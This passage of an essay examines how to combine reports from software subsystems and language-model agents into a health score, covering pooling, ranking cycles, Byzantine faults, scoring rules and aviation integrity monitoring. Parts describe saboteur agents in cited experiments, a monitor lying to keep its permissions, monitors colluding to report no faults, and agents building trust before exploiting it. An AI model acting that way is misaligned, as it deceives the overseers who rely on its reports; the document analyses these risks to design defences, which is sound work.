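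I think even the higher figure is hard to interpret. Dividing a stake in proportion to the probabilities already makes the shares add up to 1. For exclusive outcomes, where most of the gain arose, the experiment therefore compared two ways of correcting the total: scaling every probability down and subtracting from each. It didn't test leaving the total uncorrected, as a system does when it compares each specialist's probability directly with a threshold. Such a system might do worse than either kind of bettor.

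A minority of bets accounted for most of the losses. The half with the smallest residuals had no measurable loss, while the quarter with the largest residuals lost 0.221 nats per bet. An alarm set at a residual of about 0.15 would have flagged 25% of the bets, including 91% of those with the largest losses.

### Repairing the probabilities

The simplest repair is projection, which replaces the assembled probabilities with the nearest coherent set. It takes about a millisecond and needs no further answers from a model. If the real outcomes obey the declared constraints, projection also reduces the error whichever outcome occurs. For example, if exactly one of two candidates must win and each is given a probability of 0.6, the total squared error is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whoever wins. Projection changes both probabilities to 0.5, which lowers the error to 0.50.

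Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, describe a general version of this result by Predd and others. Every scoring rule under which forecasters do best by stating their real probabilities has a matching measure of distance. The coherent set of probabilities nearest to an incoherent set, by that measure, always scores better than the incoherent set.

The repair depends on the scoring rule, though. When several reports concern the same event, the distance that matches a logarithmic score gives the geometric pool, while the distance that matches squared error gives the plain average. For Profile A, these are the 0.84 and 0.75 from earlier, so repairing a contradiction involves the same choice as pooling. The guarantee covers only the total error of the four reports, so it doesn't show that 0.75 is a better estimate than the security monitor's 0.20.

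The company could instead ask the models to sort out the contradictions. In Kotawala's tests, giving the specialists web search results left the residual the same or made it worse in 20 of 30 groups. Asking another model to reconcile the answers reduced the average residual from 0.214 to 0.028. Projection removed it completely, but Kotawala acknowledges that the comparison was unfair, because projection received the constraints explicitly and the models had to infer them from text. A planner based on a strong reasoning model, which could keep questioning the specialists, eliminated the incoherence in all 200 trials but needed almost seven calls per question.

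Another option is to have every model answer every question and average the results, since averages of coherent forecasts are always coherent. With four models, this takes four times as many answers, and sending each question to one specialist was meant to avoid that extra work.

### What the residual misses

The residual covers only the connections that someone has declared. If nobody has declared that only one candidate can win, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.6 for two candidates have a residual of 0. Kotawala's method suits agents that exchange answers in a fixed format, where a program can read off the connections, but not agents that talk to one another in free text. A wrong declaration can also make the answers less accurate. For the questions with "or", projection slightly increased the squared error, though the increase could be due to chance. Kotawala attributes the increase to a few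 recorded outcomes that broke the declared relationship.

Coherent answers can also be wrong. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 have a residual of 0 even if the second candidate goes on to win. Once the system has changed 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.5 and 0.5, the result looks the same as if two agents had agreed the race was even, so the company should record the residual before it repairs the probabilities.

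The residual also doesn't show which report is mistaken. If we subtract 0.375 from each of the four sectors, we treat every specialist as equally wrong, although one of them may have been right.

### Comparisons that no score can explain

Pairwise comparisons give more information about where a disagreement lies. Suppose a company's subsystems compare three versions of a program, A, B and C. They judge A healthier than B by 2 points, B healthier than C by 2, and A healthier than C by only 1. If each version had a single health score, the first two judgements would put A 4 points above C, so no set of scores fits all three.

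*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) introduced HodgeRank, a method that separates the part of the reported comparisons that a score can account for from the rest. It finds the scores whose differences are closest to the comparisons, again by squared distance. Here, these scores are 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C.

| Comparison | Reported | Explained by scores | Left over |
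|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B over C | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A over C | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Sum of squares | 9 | 6 | 3 |

The remainder is a cycle in which A beats B by 1, B beats C by 1 and C beats A by 1. A score can't explain any of this cycle, because a number that falls from A to B and from B to C must rise from C back to A. The sums of squares of the two parts always add up to the sum of squares of the original comparisons. Here, one score accounts for two thirds of that total and the cycle for the other third. Jiang and colleagues call the size of the remainder a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking.

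Singh and Davidov (2026) explain in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* that a cyclic part upsets the order when it dominates the part that scores account for. The cyclic part in the table leaves the order intact, since A still beats both other versions and B still beats C. If C had beaten A by 1, no order would have fitted the comparisons, and the cyclic part would have made up 93% of the total.

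Cycles can arise even when every subsystem is consistent. Suppose one subsystem ranks the versions A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A. The best-fitting scores are then equal for all three versions, and the comparisons are entirely cyclic.

Averaged ratings can hide the same kind of conflict. If every subsystem rates every version and the company averages the differences between the ratings, the cyclic part is always 0, because each averaged difference equals the difference between two versions' average ratings. This holds even if half the subsystems give A 10 points and B none while the other half do the reverse. A company that uses HodgeRank on ratings therefore still has to measure how much the ratings vary across subsystems.

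### Local and global cycles

Jiang and colleagues also divide the cyclic part into a local part, which appears in loops of three options, and a global part, which appears only in longer loops. Suppose a company has compared A with B, B with C, C with D, and D with A, and the first version in each comparison won by 1. No three versions have all been compared with one another, so the company can't find the cycle by checking sets of three. If the company has compared every pair, the global part is always 0.

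The difference affects how finely the company can use a score. In the paper's example, food lovers may have cyclic preferences among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and also among caviar, foie gras and truffles, while nearly all of them prefer the second group to the first. Most of the inconsistency is then local, and the ranking is reliable between the groups but not within them. A health score with the same pattern could separate the best releases from the worst, but a small difference in score wouldn't be a reliable basis for choosing between two similar releases.

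The same mathematics applies to exchange rates. A single set of prices can explain all the rates in a market only if no loop of trades produces a gain or a loss. The supplier who collected three fees by leading a company from version 1 back to version 1 exploited such a loop.

Researchers disagree about why a language model might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. According to *Voting with the Graph* (2025), such a cycle is usually the result of random errors when the model judges answers on a single quality. A judge can produce many of these cycles and still be accurate overall. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes instead that a model may switch between several consistent orderings, which form a cycle only when researchers combine them. Its method recovers the separate orderings from the combined choices.

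Both explanations could be right for different tasks, and repeating the comparisons should help to distinguish them. Cycles from random errors should shrink or change direction as the company averages more trials, while cycles from competing criteria should persist. If the criteria do compete, the company needs a separate score for each one. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) presents a statistical model that estimates the scores and the cycles separately.

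### Reports that overlap in part

Subsystems may report different kinds of data that overlap only in part. A sheaf is a mathematical structure that specifies what each subsystem reports, which parts of the reports should match, and how to extract those parts for comparison. In an example from *6G Reasoning Agent Societies* (2026), two agents each track two of three quantities, and a third agent tracks all three. Each of the first two has to agree with the third only about the two quantities it tracks.

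Robinson (2016), in *Sheaves are the canonical data structure for sensor integration*, measures disagreement by the consistency radius, which is the largest mismatch in the system. A radius of 0 means all the reports fit together. *Learning Multi-Agent Coordination via Sheaf-ADMM* (2026) instead measures total disagreement by adding up the squared mismatches. Both figures can hide how widespread a problem is. One mismatch of 0.3 gives the same radius as ten of them, and ten mismatches of 0.3 give almost the same sum of squares as a single mismatch of 0.95.

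Robinson's simulated search for a crashed airliner shows that the radius can be misleading. The search combined a flight plan, radar readings, a satellite image and bearings from two radio direction finders. With small random errors in all the measurements, the radius was 15.7 km. In another run, one direction finder also had a bias of 2°, yet the radius fell to 11.6 km. Anyone looking only at the radius would have thought the data had improved.

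Robinson learned much more from the individual mismatches than from the radius. Only those involving the biased direction finder were high, which was enough to identify it as the source of the problem without prior knowledge of the bias. The radius didn't show this because it reflects only the largest mismatch, so an additional error raises it only if that error is larger still. Which mismatch counts as the largest also depends on how the designer puts kilometres, hours and degrees on one scale, as with the qualities in a composite index.

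Robinson (2018), in *Assignments to sheaves of pseudometric spaces*, addresses the problem by using a local consistency radius, which covers only part of the system. A simplified version that takes the difference between two reports as their mismatch works for Profile A. The radius is 0.75 for all four subsystems, but only 0.05 for the tester, the planner and the data checker. A company can raise the tolerance in steps to see which subsystems agree at each level. At a tolerance of 0.1, the security monitor agrees with none of the others.

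Locating the disagreement doesn't explain it. Engineers who run residual tests on redundant sensors assume that the odd one out is faulty, but a security monitor that disagrees with the other subsystems may be right. If only two subsystems overlap, there is no odd one out.

The designer also has to decide in advance which parts of the reports should match. *Topological Sheaves of Irreducibility* (2026) points out that someone who builds the sheaf after seeing the results can choose one that produces the desired finding. For agents that share variables, the paper proposes using the system's interface specification to determine what should match before any evaluation.

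### Conflict between groups and within them

Two systems with the same amount of disagreement can differ in how well they cope with it. For example, two countries might each be split evenly between two hostile factions. The factions live in separate regions in one country, while every town is evenly split in the other. A national poll would give the same result in both.

The variance split can distinguish the two countries if we replace the report with the share of each town that supports the first faction. The total variance is 0.25 in both. In the country with separate regions, every town's share is either 0 or 1, so all the variance is between towns. In the mixed country, every town's share is 0.5, so all the variance is within towns.

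Some writers who think of an agent as a coalition of smaller agents use this contrast to distinguish coherence from well-foundedness. A system is coherent to the extent that it acts as if it had consistent goals and beliefs. It is well-founded to the extent that conflicts between its parts don't cause conflicts inside those parts. Neither country is coherent, but the one with separate regions is better founded. Its regions can agree on a border or a truce, and its town councils still work. The mixed country has nowhere to draw a border, and even after a national compromise, people would live next door to their former enemies. Similarly, a company can disconnect a group of agents that conflicts with the others, but that doesn't help if every group contains the same conflict.

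A system can also look coherent because it suppresses dissent. In a dictatorship, disagreement may survive only within families or in people's private thoughts, and it can break out again if the government loses control. Averaging can hide disagreement without coercion. Suppose a company has four teams, each with a tester, a planner, a data checker and a security monitor whose reports match Profile A. If each team passes on only its average, the company receives four reports of 0.75, which is Profile B. The spread between the teams is 0, and the whole spread of 0.10125 is within them. The company could detect this disagreement by asking each team for its spread as well as its average.

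Suppressing dissent may still be worthwhile when a single large loss would be fatal. It arguably makes results worse on average but more predictable, while open dissent can lead to reform or breakdown. This trade-off seems less severe for software, because a company can record a monitor's objection without letting it block a release.

Well-foundedness has no precise definition yet, and the case for it rests on analogies with countries, companies and marriages. The variance split captures only part of the idea, because it shows where people disagree but not whether a conflict at the top caused the conflicts below.

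A further objection is that some conflicts should spread. When a virus takes over some of the body's cells, the rest of the body should fight them, and employees should take sides if one of two feuding managers is embezzling money. Similarly, if a security monitor discovers that an agent is stealing passwords, every other agent should stop cooperating with that agent, and a design that confined the dispute to the monitor and the thief would prevent this. One possible rule is that a conflict should spread only when it threatens the whole system's survival, but people would disagree about which conflicts qualify.

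## Protecting the score from faulty and dishonest subsystems

In Profile A, the security monitor reports 0.20 and the average is 0.75. If the monitor breaks, or an attacker takes it over, and it reports 1.0 instead, the average rises to 0.95 and passes the 0.8 threshold. Any report above 0.40 from this monitor would also lift the average above 0.8.

In an average of n equally weighted reports, one subsystem can move the result by at most 1/n, which is 0.25 for four subsystems. Rules that multiply the reports have no such limit. If the tester reports 0, geometric pooling returns 0 for Profile A, whatever the other three report. The company can limit the damage by treating every report below 0.01 as 0.01 and every one above 0.99 as 0.99. Even then, the tester could lower the geometric pool from 0.84 to 0.45.

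### Medians and trimmed means

An extreme report has little effect on a median. If the security monitor reports 1.0, the median of Profile A rises only from 0.925 to 0.95. A trimmed mean drops the k highest and k lowest reports and averages the rest. With four reports and k = 1, it equals the median. With ten reports and k = 2, it averages the middle six, so it uses more of the profile than the median does.

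If at most k subsystems are faulty, the trimmed mean always lies within the range of the sound reports. To see why, suppose a faulty report remains after trimming and is higher than every sound report. The k reports dropped from the top are at least as high, so they must be faulty too, which makes k + 1 faulty reports, one more than assumed. The same reasoning applies at the bottom.

The drawback of this protection is that a lone correct dissenter has no more influence than a lone faulty one. The earlier estimates for Profile A were 0.20 if the security monitor's warning is sound and about 0.93 if the monitor is broken. Given those estimates, releasing the version is correct only if fewer than about 18% of such lone warnings are sound. A company can check its records for the actual share, and if it adopts the median without doing so, it is assuming that the share is below that threshold.

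Robust averages work better among subsystems that do the same job. The company could run three security monitors on the same components and use their median as the security report. If they report 0.20, 0.25 and 1.0, the median is 0.25, so the security report still warns of a problem despite the faulty monitor's 1.0. This fails if the monitors make the same mistakes, as language models often do.

### Conflicting copies of one report

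The examples so far assume that one program receives every report. In a system spread over several servers, each server may compute its own score. A faulty monitor can then send 1.0 to one server and 0.20 to another. With the other reports from Profile A, the first server averages 0.95 and releases the version, while the second averages 0.75 and holds it back.

Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), describe the problem of faulty and dishonest subsystems in terms of generals who surround a city and communicate by messenger. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, and any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

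Three generals can't guarantee agreement if one is a traitor. Suppose the commander orders Lieutenant 1 to attack, and Lieutenant 2 claims that the commander ordered a retreat. Lieutenant 1 can't tell whether the commander or Lieutenant 2 is lying. Since the commander may be loyal, Lieutenant 1 has to attack. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 has to retreat if the commander orders him to. A traitorous commander can therefore make one lieutenant attack and the other retreat by sending them different orders.

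With four generals, the lieutenants can forward the order to one another, and each can follow the majority of the three versions he has. In general, coping with m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals, so more than two thirds must be loyal. The four subsystems in the release example can therefore cope with one that is faulty or dishonest. The same bound applies even if the generals only need to attack within ten minutes of one another.

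The bound assumes that a sender can pass on any message, including a false one. If subsystems sign their reports with unforgeable signatures, a server can prove what it received, and a solution exists for any number of traitors. A central program that collects every report also avoids the problem, but then the company has to trust it.

These protocols ensure that the sound parts of a system agree, but not that what they agree on is true. If the security monitor is sound but mistaken, every sound server has to use its mistaken figure. Lamport and colleagues also want to stop a few traitors from making the loyal generals adopt a bad plan, but they don't define a bad plan. They suggest a majority vote, since traitors can change its result only when the loyal generals are almost equally divided, "in which case neither decision could be called bad". That doesn't always hold for a software release,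 because sound subsystems may be equally divided when half of them have seen a vulnerability and the other half haven't looked.

### Incentives for honest reports

If a subsystem learns from rewards, the company can try to choose rewards that make honesty pay. When outcomes become known, it can use a proper scoring rule, the kind that rewards honest forecasts. Squared error is one such rule: the penalty is (1 − p)² if the version proves safe and p² if it proves unsafe, where p is the report. A monitor that believes the probability is q expects a penalty of

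q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The monitor can't change q(1 − q), so it minimizes its expected penalty by reporting q. A penalty equal to the absolute difference between report and outcome wouldn't work, because a monitor that believed the probability was 0.8 would expect a penalty of 0.32 for reporting 0.8 but only 0.20 for reporting 1.

A proper scoring rule can fail if the report affects whether anyone learns the outcome. Suppose the security monitor in Profile A estimates a 0.70 probability that a version is safe. If it reports 0.70, the average is 0.875, the company releases the version, and the monitor's expected penalty is 0.21. If it reports 0.40, the company halts the release, nobody finds out whether the version was safe, and the monitor receives no penalty. The company can correct this by thoroughly testing a random 5% of halted versions and multiplying the penalty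 on those by 20, which makes the expected penalty the same whether or not the company releases the version.

The problem is harder when the score also determines the monitor's own permissions. Suppose the monitor's honest estimate is 0.20, but it keeps its access only if the average exceeds 0.8. Reporting just over 0.40 adds only about 0.2² = 0.04 to its expected penalty, so the monitor gains by lying if access is worth more than that. Higher penalties reduce the size of the lies but don't eliminate them. If the company multiplies the penalty by 100 and access is worth 1, lies of up to 0.1 still benefit the monitor.

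Other subsystems report their preferences instead of their estimates. Suppose five subsystems prefer to release a version to 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% and 100% of users, and each prefers sizes closer to its own choice. The median is 10%. The subsystem that prefers 1% can't lower the median by asking for less, and asking for more than 10% would only raise it. The average would be about 33%, and the subsystem that prefers 50% could raise it to about 43% by asking for 100%.

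Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that the median resists strategic reports whenever preferences have this single-peaked form. The company can also add fixed votes without losing this protection. If it adds three votes for 0% to the votes of four subsystems, the median of all seven is the lowest of the four, so the minimum rule resists strategic reports too.

This result applies to agents' preferences, but a health score has to combine their beliefs about the system's condition. An agent that keeps its permissions only if the score passes 0.8 prefers a high score whatever that condition is, so it can report 1.0 and be truthful about its preference. The median limits how far one such agent can move the score, but if most of the agents have the same incentive and report 1.0, the median is also 1.0.

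Many choices don't fit on a line. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s that if at least three options can win and voters may rank them in any order, every voting rule that doesn't use chance is either a dictatorship or open to manipulation. In the earlier example, patch beat release by 7 points to 6, although three of the five subsystems preferred release. If two of those three move patch to the bottom of their lists, release wins 6 to 5, and if ties go to release, only one of them needs to do so.

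The theorem doesn't cover a majority vote between two options, such as release and halt, because nobody gains by voting against the option they prefer. This is no longer true if votes affect permissions. An agent might want the company to release a version but vote to halt because a record of caution helps it keep its access.

### Weighting subsystems by their record

The company can also learn how much to trust each subsystem. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, describe a method for teams of language-model agents. Every agent starts with the same credibility, such as 0.5. After each question, a judge, which is another language model, gives the team's answer a reward r from −1 to 1 and estimates each agent's contribution, c. The program then updates each agent's credibility:

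new credibility = old credibility × (1 + η × c × r).

The learning rate, η, controls how fast credibility changes. If η is 0.2 and c is 0.5, credibility rises from 0.5 to 0.55 after a perfect answer and falls to 0.45 after the worst possible one. The system either uses the credibility scores to weight the agents' answers or passes the scores to a coordinating model that writes the final answer.

The main tests used teams of five small models, three of which had instructions to introduce subtle errors. Giving the coordinator credibility figures usually raised accuracy by 5 to 26 percentage points. On school mathematics problems, for example, the accuracy of a team of Qwen2.5 agents rose from 65% to 75.5%. In one case, with Mistral agents answering research questions, accuracy fell by 7 points.

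Plain majority voting did better than credibility weights on the school mathematics problems, even though three of the five agents were saboteurs. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that the saboteurs sometimes switched to the correct answer during the discussion. They acknowledge that real attackers may be less predictable and escape detection.

A team with a hostile majority can succeed here, despite the two-thirds bound for Byzantine agreement, because the judge and the coordinator are trusted outsiders. The method therefore depends heavily on the judge. When a small Llama model replaced GPT-4o mini as judge, the Qwen2.5 team's accuracy on the mathematics problems dropped by 54%. The usual judge also graded code badly. On 50 coding problems, a single agent was right 32% of the time before any discussion, while the credibility-weighted teams were right at most 16% of the time. The paper acknowledges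 that giving such tasks directly to a stronger judge might be more effective.

An attacker can also build a good record and then exploit it. An agent could report honestly on a hundred minor releases, then lie about an important one. Slow updates, like the moving average in Microsoft's toolkit, also slow the loss of trust.

*To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that rates each message on six qualities before another agent acts on it: factual accuracy, logical consistency, relevance, bias, clarity and language quality. The ratings come from a language model's attention, the weights it gives to different parts of its input. The system blocks a message that fails on any quality and keeps a record of each agent's failures. On messages that the researchers had written or selected to fail on exactly one quality, this method separated good from bad more clearly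 than asking GPT-4o for ratings. But a score of 0.95 reported without explanation contains no argument to check, so the method suits agents that explain their figures.

### Trust that agents don't use

Identifying an unreliable agent doesn't help unless the others act on that knowledge. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five agents negotiated over a series of 20 projects. A deal needed four votes, and one agent had the secret goal of making every negotiation fail. Each project had at least one deal acceptable to all four honest agents, so they could always have succeeded without the saboteur.

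After each negotiation, each agent updated how much it trusted every other agent. In one method, the agent counted good observations (r) and bad ones (s), and a program discounted older evidence and set trust to (r + 1) / (r + s + 2). This is the probability formula from subjective logic with a base rate of 0.5. In the other methods, the agent rated its peers using either a fixed list of criteria or its own.

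Agents running on the two models the study focused on, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, soon identified the saboteur. By the fifth negotiation in the main setting, 82.5% to 100% of assessments ranked it least trustworthy. But giving agents the trust figures without advice on how to use them never significantly increased the number of deals. When the instructions also explained how to use trust in proposals and votes, Grok agents reached deals in up to 68.5% of negotiations, compared with 45.5% without trust figures.

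Sarker and colleagues then paired the new instructions with the trust figures from the runs without advice. In the setting where Grok had gained most, this alone raised the share of deals by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points, so the agents already had enough information to do better. The same instructions with random trust figures produced no significant gain. Gemini formed the most accurate trust figures but didn't benefit measurably from the advice.

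Many failures were near misses in which one honest agent, holding out for better terms, joined the saboteur in rejecting an acceptable deal. That agent noticed in only 0.8% of these cases that its vote was decisive.

A formula that weights reports by trust avoids this problem because it always uses the figures. But the study also gives a reason to be cautious about automatic cut-offs. With the counting method, average trust in the saboteur stayed between 0.42 and 0.51, while trust in honest agents rose to between 0.75 and 0.80. A rule that removed permissions from agents below 0.4 would usually have missed the saboteur, even though the saboteur nearly always ranked last in trust. Each group had only one saboteur, so the study can't show what happens when several vouch for one another.

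### Rewards for agreement

Some systems treat agreement with peers as a sign that an agent is trustworthy. Jamshidi, Nikanjam and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Multi-Agent Control for Robust Contextual Reasoning in LLMs*, present a controller that sends each request to three language models and selects the answer with the highest trust score:

trust = α × support + β × agreement − γ × drift.

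The controller is meant to stop attackers from planting false information or instructions that influence later answers. Support measures how well an answer's claims follow from claims the controller has already accepted. Agreement is the answer's average similarity to the other two answers. Drift measures how far the answer would shift the accepted context.

In a test of 500 turns, 172 of which contained attacks, no attack succeeded against the full controller. Attacks succeeded in 2.9% of turns without the agreement term and in 9.6% under a majority vote among the three models. Jamshidi and colleagues assume that an attacker controls at most one of the three models, and they warn that support and agreement don't guarantee correctness.

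The formula may also reject a correct answer when the other models share an error, a risk the test didn't measure. Suppose two models give the same wrong answer and the third gives the right one, which has a similarity of 0.2 to the others. Agreement is (1 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.6 for the wrong answers and 0.2 for the right one. If β is 1, the right answer needs an advantage of more than 0.4 on the other two terms. A new discovery is unlikely to have that advantage, because it has little support among accepted claims and may shift the context more than a familiar error would. Winning margins in the test averaged only about 0.04, so a small difference in agreement could decide many selections.

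The experiment provides no evidence on whether agents would learn to conform. Each model answered without seeing the other answers from that turn, and nobody trained the models on their trust scores. But if a company used such a score for training or permissions, an agent could gain by guessing what its peers would write, and the score would then suppress dissent that the company needs to hear.

A company can learn from peers' reports without rewarding monitors simply for agreeing. Peer prediction, which *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) traces to a 2005 paper by Miller and others, rewards a report for how well it predicts the report of a randomly chosen peer. Suppose two monitors inspect each version. When one finds a fault, the other also finds one 40% of the time, and when one finds nothing, the other finds a fault 5% of the time. If the company rewarded agreement, a monitor that found a fault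 would do better to hide it, because its peer would probably report none.

Under peer prediction, the company treats a report of a fault as a 0.40 forecast that the peer will also report one, and a report of no fault as a 0.05 forecast. It then applies the squared penalty from the earlier example. A monitor that has found a fault therefore has a lower expected penalty if it reports the fault (0.24) than if it reports no fault (0.36), even though the peer will probably disagree.

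The monitors could still collude. If both always report no fault, each gets a penalty of 0.0025, while an honest monitor with an honest peer has an expected penalty of at least 0.0475. *Theorist Toolbox* notes that uninformative strategies like this can do at least as well as honesty. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models. It proves that when the pool of agents is large, honesty is approximately the best response to honest peers, even if the agents start from different beliefs, but this doesn't rule out collusion.

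Tying permissions to scores can also weaken the incentive to report honestly. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that traditional methods make honesty maximize the expected score, and assume that each extra point is worth the same to the agent. A permission threshold violates this assumption. Suppose an honest report earns 0 or 10 points with equal probability, and a dishonest one always earns 4. Honesty earns more on average, but if the agent loses its access below 3 points, lying is safer.

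Zhang and colleagues propose a stricter standard: an agent must be at least as likely to reach any given score by being honest as by lying. They found that no existing peer-prediction method met it without strong assumptions. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) prove that a method for rankings can meet it by rewarding two reporters for each pair of items they put in the same order. So a reward for agreement doesn't always favour conformity. But their proof depends on assumptions about how reporters' information is related. It covers standard models that treat rankings as noisy copies of one true order, and those models poorly describe a case where only one monitor has seen a fault.

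### When the score becomes a target

Goodhart's law comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. A health score is vulnerable if the people or agents it covers can raise it without improving the system. Suppose 6 of the 8 measurements in a Kayenta group pass, for a score of 75. Instead of fixing the two failures, a team could add 32 measurements that always pass. Then 38 of 40 would pass, and the score would rise to 95, Spinnaker's suggested pass mark, even though every measurement was accurate.

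Selection can have a similar effect without any gaming. Suppose a company tests 100 equally good agents and gives extra permissions to the top scorer. If random error in the scores has a standard deviation of 20 points, the top score will be about 50 points too high on average.

The most direct countermeasure is to give subsystems less influence over their own scores. The company can leave an agent's own report out of any score that sets the agent's permissions, and have someone outside the team under review choose the measurements. It can also keep some tests secret or change them often. Ebrahimi and colleagues hide the contribution figures from their agents for this reason. However, an agent's owner can't challenge a mistake in a calculation that the company keeps secret.

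Random audits let the company check a few reports thoroughly. If a lie gains an agent 1 unit and the company audits 5% of reports, the penalty has to be more than 20 units to deter it. Removing a software agent's permissions may be the harshest penalty the company has. If those permissions are worth only 10 units to the agent, the company has to audit more than 10% of its reports.

The company should also compare the score with something that doesn't feed into it, such as the number of serious incidents each month. If scores rise for half a year and incidents don't fall, the score has probably stopped measuring health. The company also has to keep the incident count out of its permission rules, or teams will have a reason to stop reporting incidents.

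## Letting the score trigger action

In satellite navigation, a number computed from disagreement governs what the system does. An aircraft's receiver calculates its position from several satellites, and the crew can't check it visually in cloud, so the receiver itself has to determine within seconds whether the position is safe to use.

Integrity is the engineering term for how far a user can trust this information. *Integrity* (2011), an entry in Navipedia, the European Space Agency's online reference work, defines it using three terms. The alert limit is the largest position error the operation can tolerate. The time to alert is the longest the system may take to warn the crew once the error is too large. The integrity risk is the probability that, at any moment, the error exceeds the alert limit. Aviation usually judges accuracy by the error a system stays within 95% of the time, but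 integrity requirements use figures between 99.999% and 99.9999999%.

The receiver can't measure its actual error, so it calculates a protection level, a distance the error will exceed with no more than the permitted probability. If the alert limit is 35 m and the protection level is 50 m, the receiver marks its position as unavailable, even if the actual error is 2 m. The crew then relies on other instruments.

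### Testing redundant readings against one another

The protection level is valid only if the receiver also looks for faulty signals. The standard method is receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). *Fault Detection and Exclusion Using Solution Separation and Chi-Squared ARAIM* (Joerger and Pervan, 2016) explains that a receiver using one satellite system needs four satellites to find its position, a fifth to detect that one is faulty, and a sixth to exclude it. The receiver finds the position that best fits all the signals, measures each signal's distance from that fit, called its residual, and adds up the squared residuals.

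Joerger and Pervan illustrate the method with three measurements of a single quantity. Suppose these come from three altimeters with independent errors that have a standard deviation, σ, of 10 m. They read 1000, 1005 and 1060 m, so their average, m, is 1021.7 m. The test statistic is

T = [(1000 − m)² + (1005 − m)² + (1060 − m)²] / σ² = 22.2.

If all three altimeters were working, T would follow a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom and would exceed 13.8 only 0.1% of the time. A value of 22.2 therefore sets off the alarm.

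The system finds the faulty altimeter by repeating the test on each pair. With two readings, the limit for the same false alarm rate is 10.8. Leaving out the first altimeter gives 15.1, the second 18.0, and the third 0.1. Only the last pair passes, so the system drops the third altimeter and uses the average of the other two, 1002.5 m. If no pair had passed, the crew would have had to do without the altimeters.

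The altimeters can pass the test even when one is faulty. If two were exactly right, the third could be wrong by 45 m without pushing T above 13.8, and that error would move the average by 15 m. The protection level has to cover such errors as well as ordinary random ones.

Joerger and Pervan show that exclusion lowers the risk of having to break off an approach but raises the integrity risk, because the system may exclude the wrong signal. Suppose the true altitude is 1000 m, one altimeter reads 1000 m, and the other two share a fault and read 1060 and 1062 m. T is 24.8, and the only pair that passes is the faulty one, so the system excludes the correct altimeter. *Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels for Tightly Coupled GNSS/IMU Integration in Urban Canyons* (2026) addresses the same risk among tall buildings, where reflections can distort several signals at once. Its design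 excludes satellites one at a time only as a first screen, stops after excluding two, and tests the remaining signals again later.

### Faults that every reading shares

If a shared error adds 60 m to all three of the original readings, they become 1060, 1065 and 1120 m. The average also rises by 60 m, so every residual stays the same and T is still 22.2. The system again excludes the third altimeter and reports 1062.5 m, which is 60 m too high. T would also be 22.2 if the shared error were 600 m.

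*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) adapts RAIM to a neural network that locates an aircraft by finding points on the runway in a camera image. If the errors in those points exactly match the effect of a change in the aircraft's position, the calculation treats them as a change in position and the residuals stay the same. Without any assumptions about which faults can occur, the protection level would be infinite. Engineers therefore list the possible faults, assign each a probability, and reserve a small part of the permitted risk for rare combinations that the system doesn't check. The guarantee depends on how complete and accurate that list is.

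A fault of this kind is a recognized threat to GPS. GPS needs figures for the Earth's orientation to convert between coordinates fixed to the stars and coordinates fixed to the ground. If those figures are wrong, the errors of all the satellites are consistent with one another. *New Advanced RAIM with Improved Availability for Detecting Constellation-wide Faults* (Lee, 2013) proves that RAIM with one satellite system can't detect such a fault, however large. It proposes adding a second, independent system, such as Europe's Galileo, on the assumption that only one of the two is faulty at a time.

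Altimeters nearly caused an accident in this way in May 2022, when an Airbus A320 was approaching Paris in rain. The crew were using altimeters that convert air pressure into altitude. According to BEA's *Serious incident to the Airbus A320 registered 9H-EMU operated by Airhub Airlines* (2024), a safety leaflet from the French accident investigators, the controller gave them a pressure setting of 1011 instead of 1001. Neither the airline nor the manufacturer required a check against another source. That error makes an altimeter read roughly 80 m too high, and all altimeters with the same setting would agree. The radio altimeter, which doesn't depend on air pressure, recorded a minimum height of 6 feet above the ground, 0.8 nautical miles short of the runway, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A320-233 9H-EMU, Monday 23 May 2022*. The crew climbed away, then flew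 a second approach with the same wrong setting before they saw the runway and corrected their path.

RAIM can govern because its signals all relate to one physical quantity, engineers know how large the normal errors are, there are more signals than the position requires, and the crew has a safe response to an alarm. The release example is much weaker on all four counts. The tester and the security monitor may have examined different things. Nobody knows how large the normal error is in a report of 0.95. Four subsystems that share evidence may count as fewer than two independent ones. Holding back a version is unsafe if it fixes a hole that attackers are already using.

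### Healthy according to the monitor, broken for the user

Computing services have plenty of redundancy, but they often lack a monitor that measures whether the service is working for its users. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017), which draws on incidents at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, defines a gray failure as a case in which at least one application using a system detects a problem while the system's own monitor reports that the system is healthy. For example, the part of a server that handles requests may be stuck while another part keeps sending the regular "heartbeat" signal that the monitor relies on, so users get no answers and nothing triggers a repair.

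A disagreement measure that covers only the monitors can't reveal this, because the monitors may all report good health while the reports of users who disagree never enter the profile.

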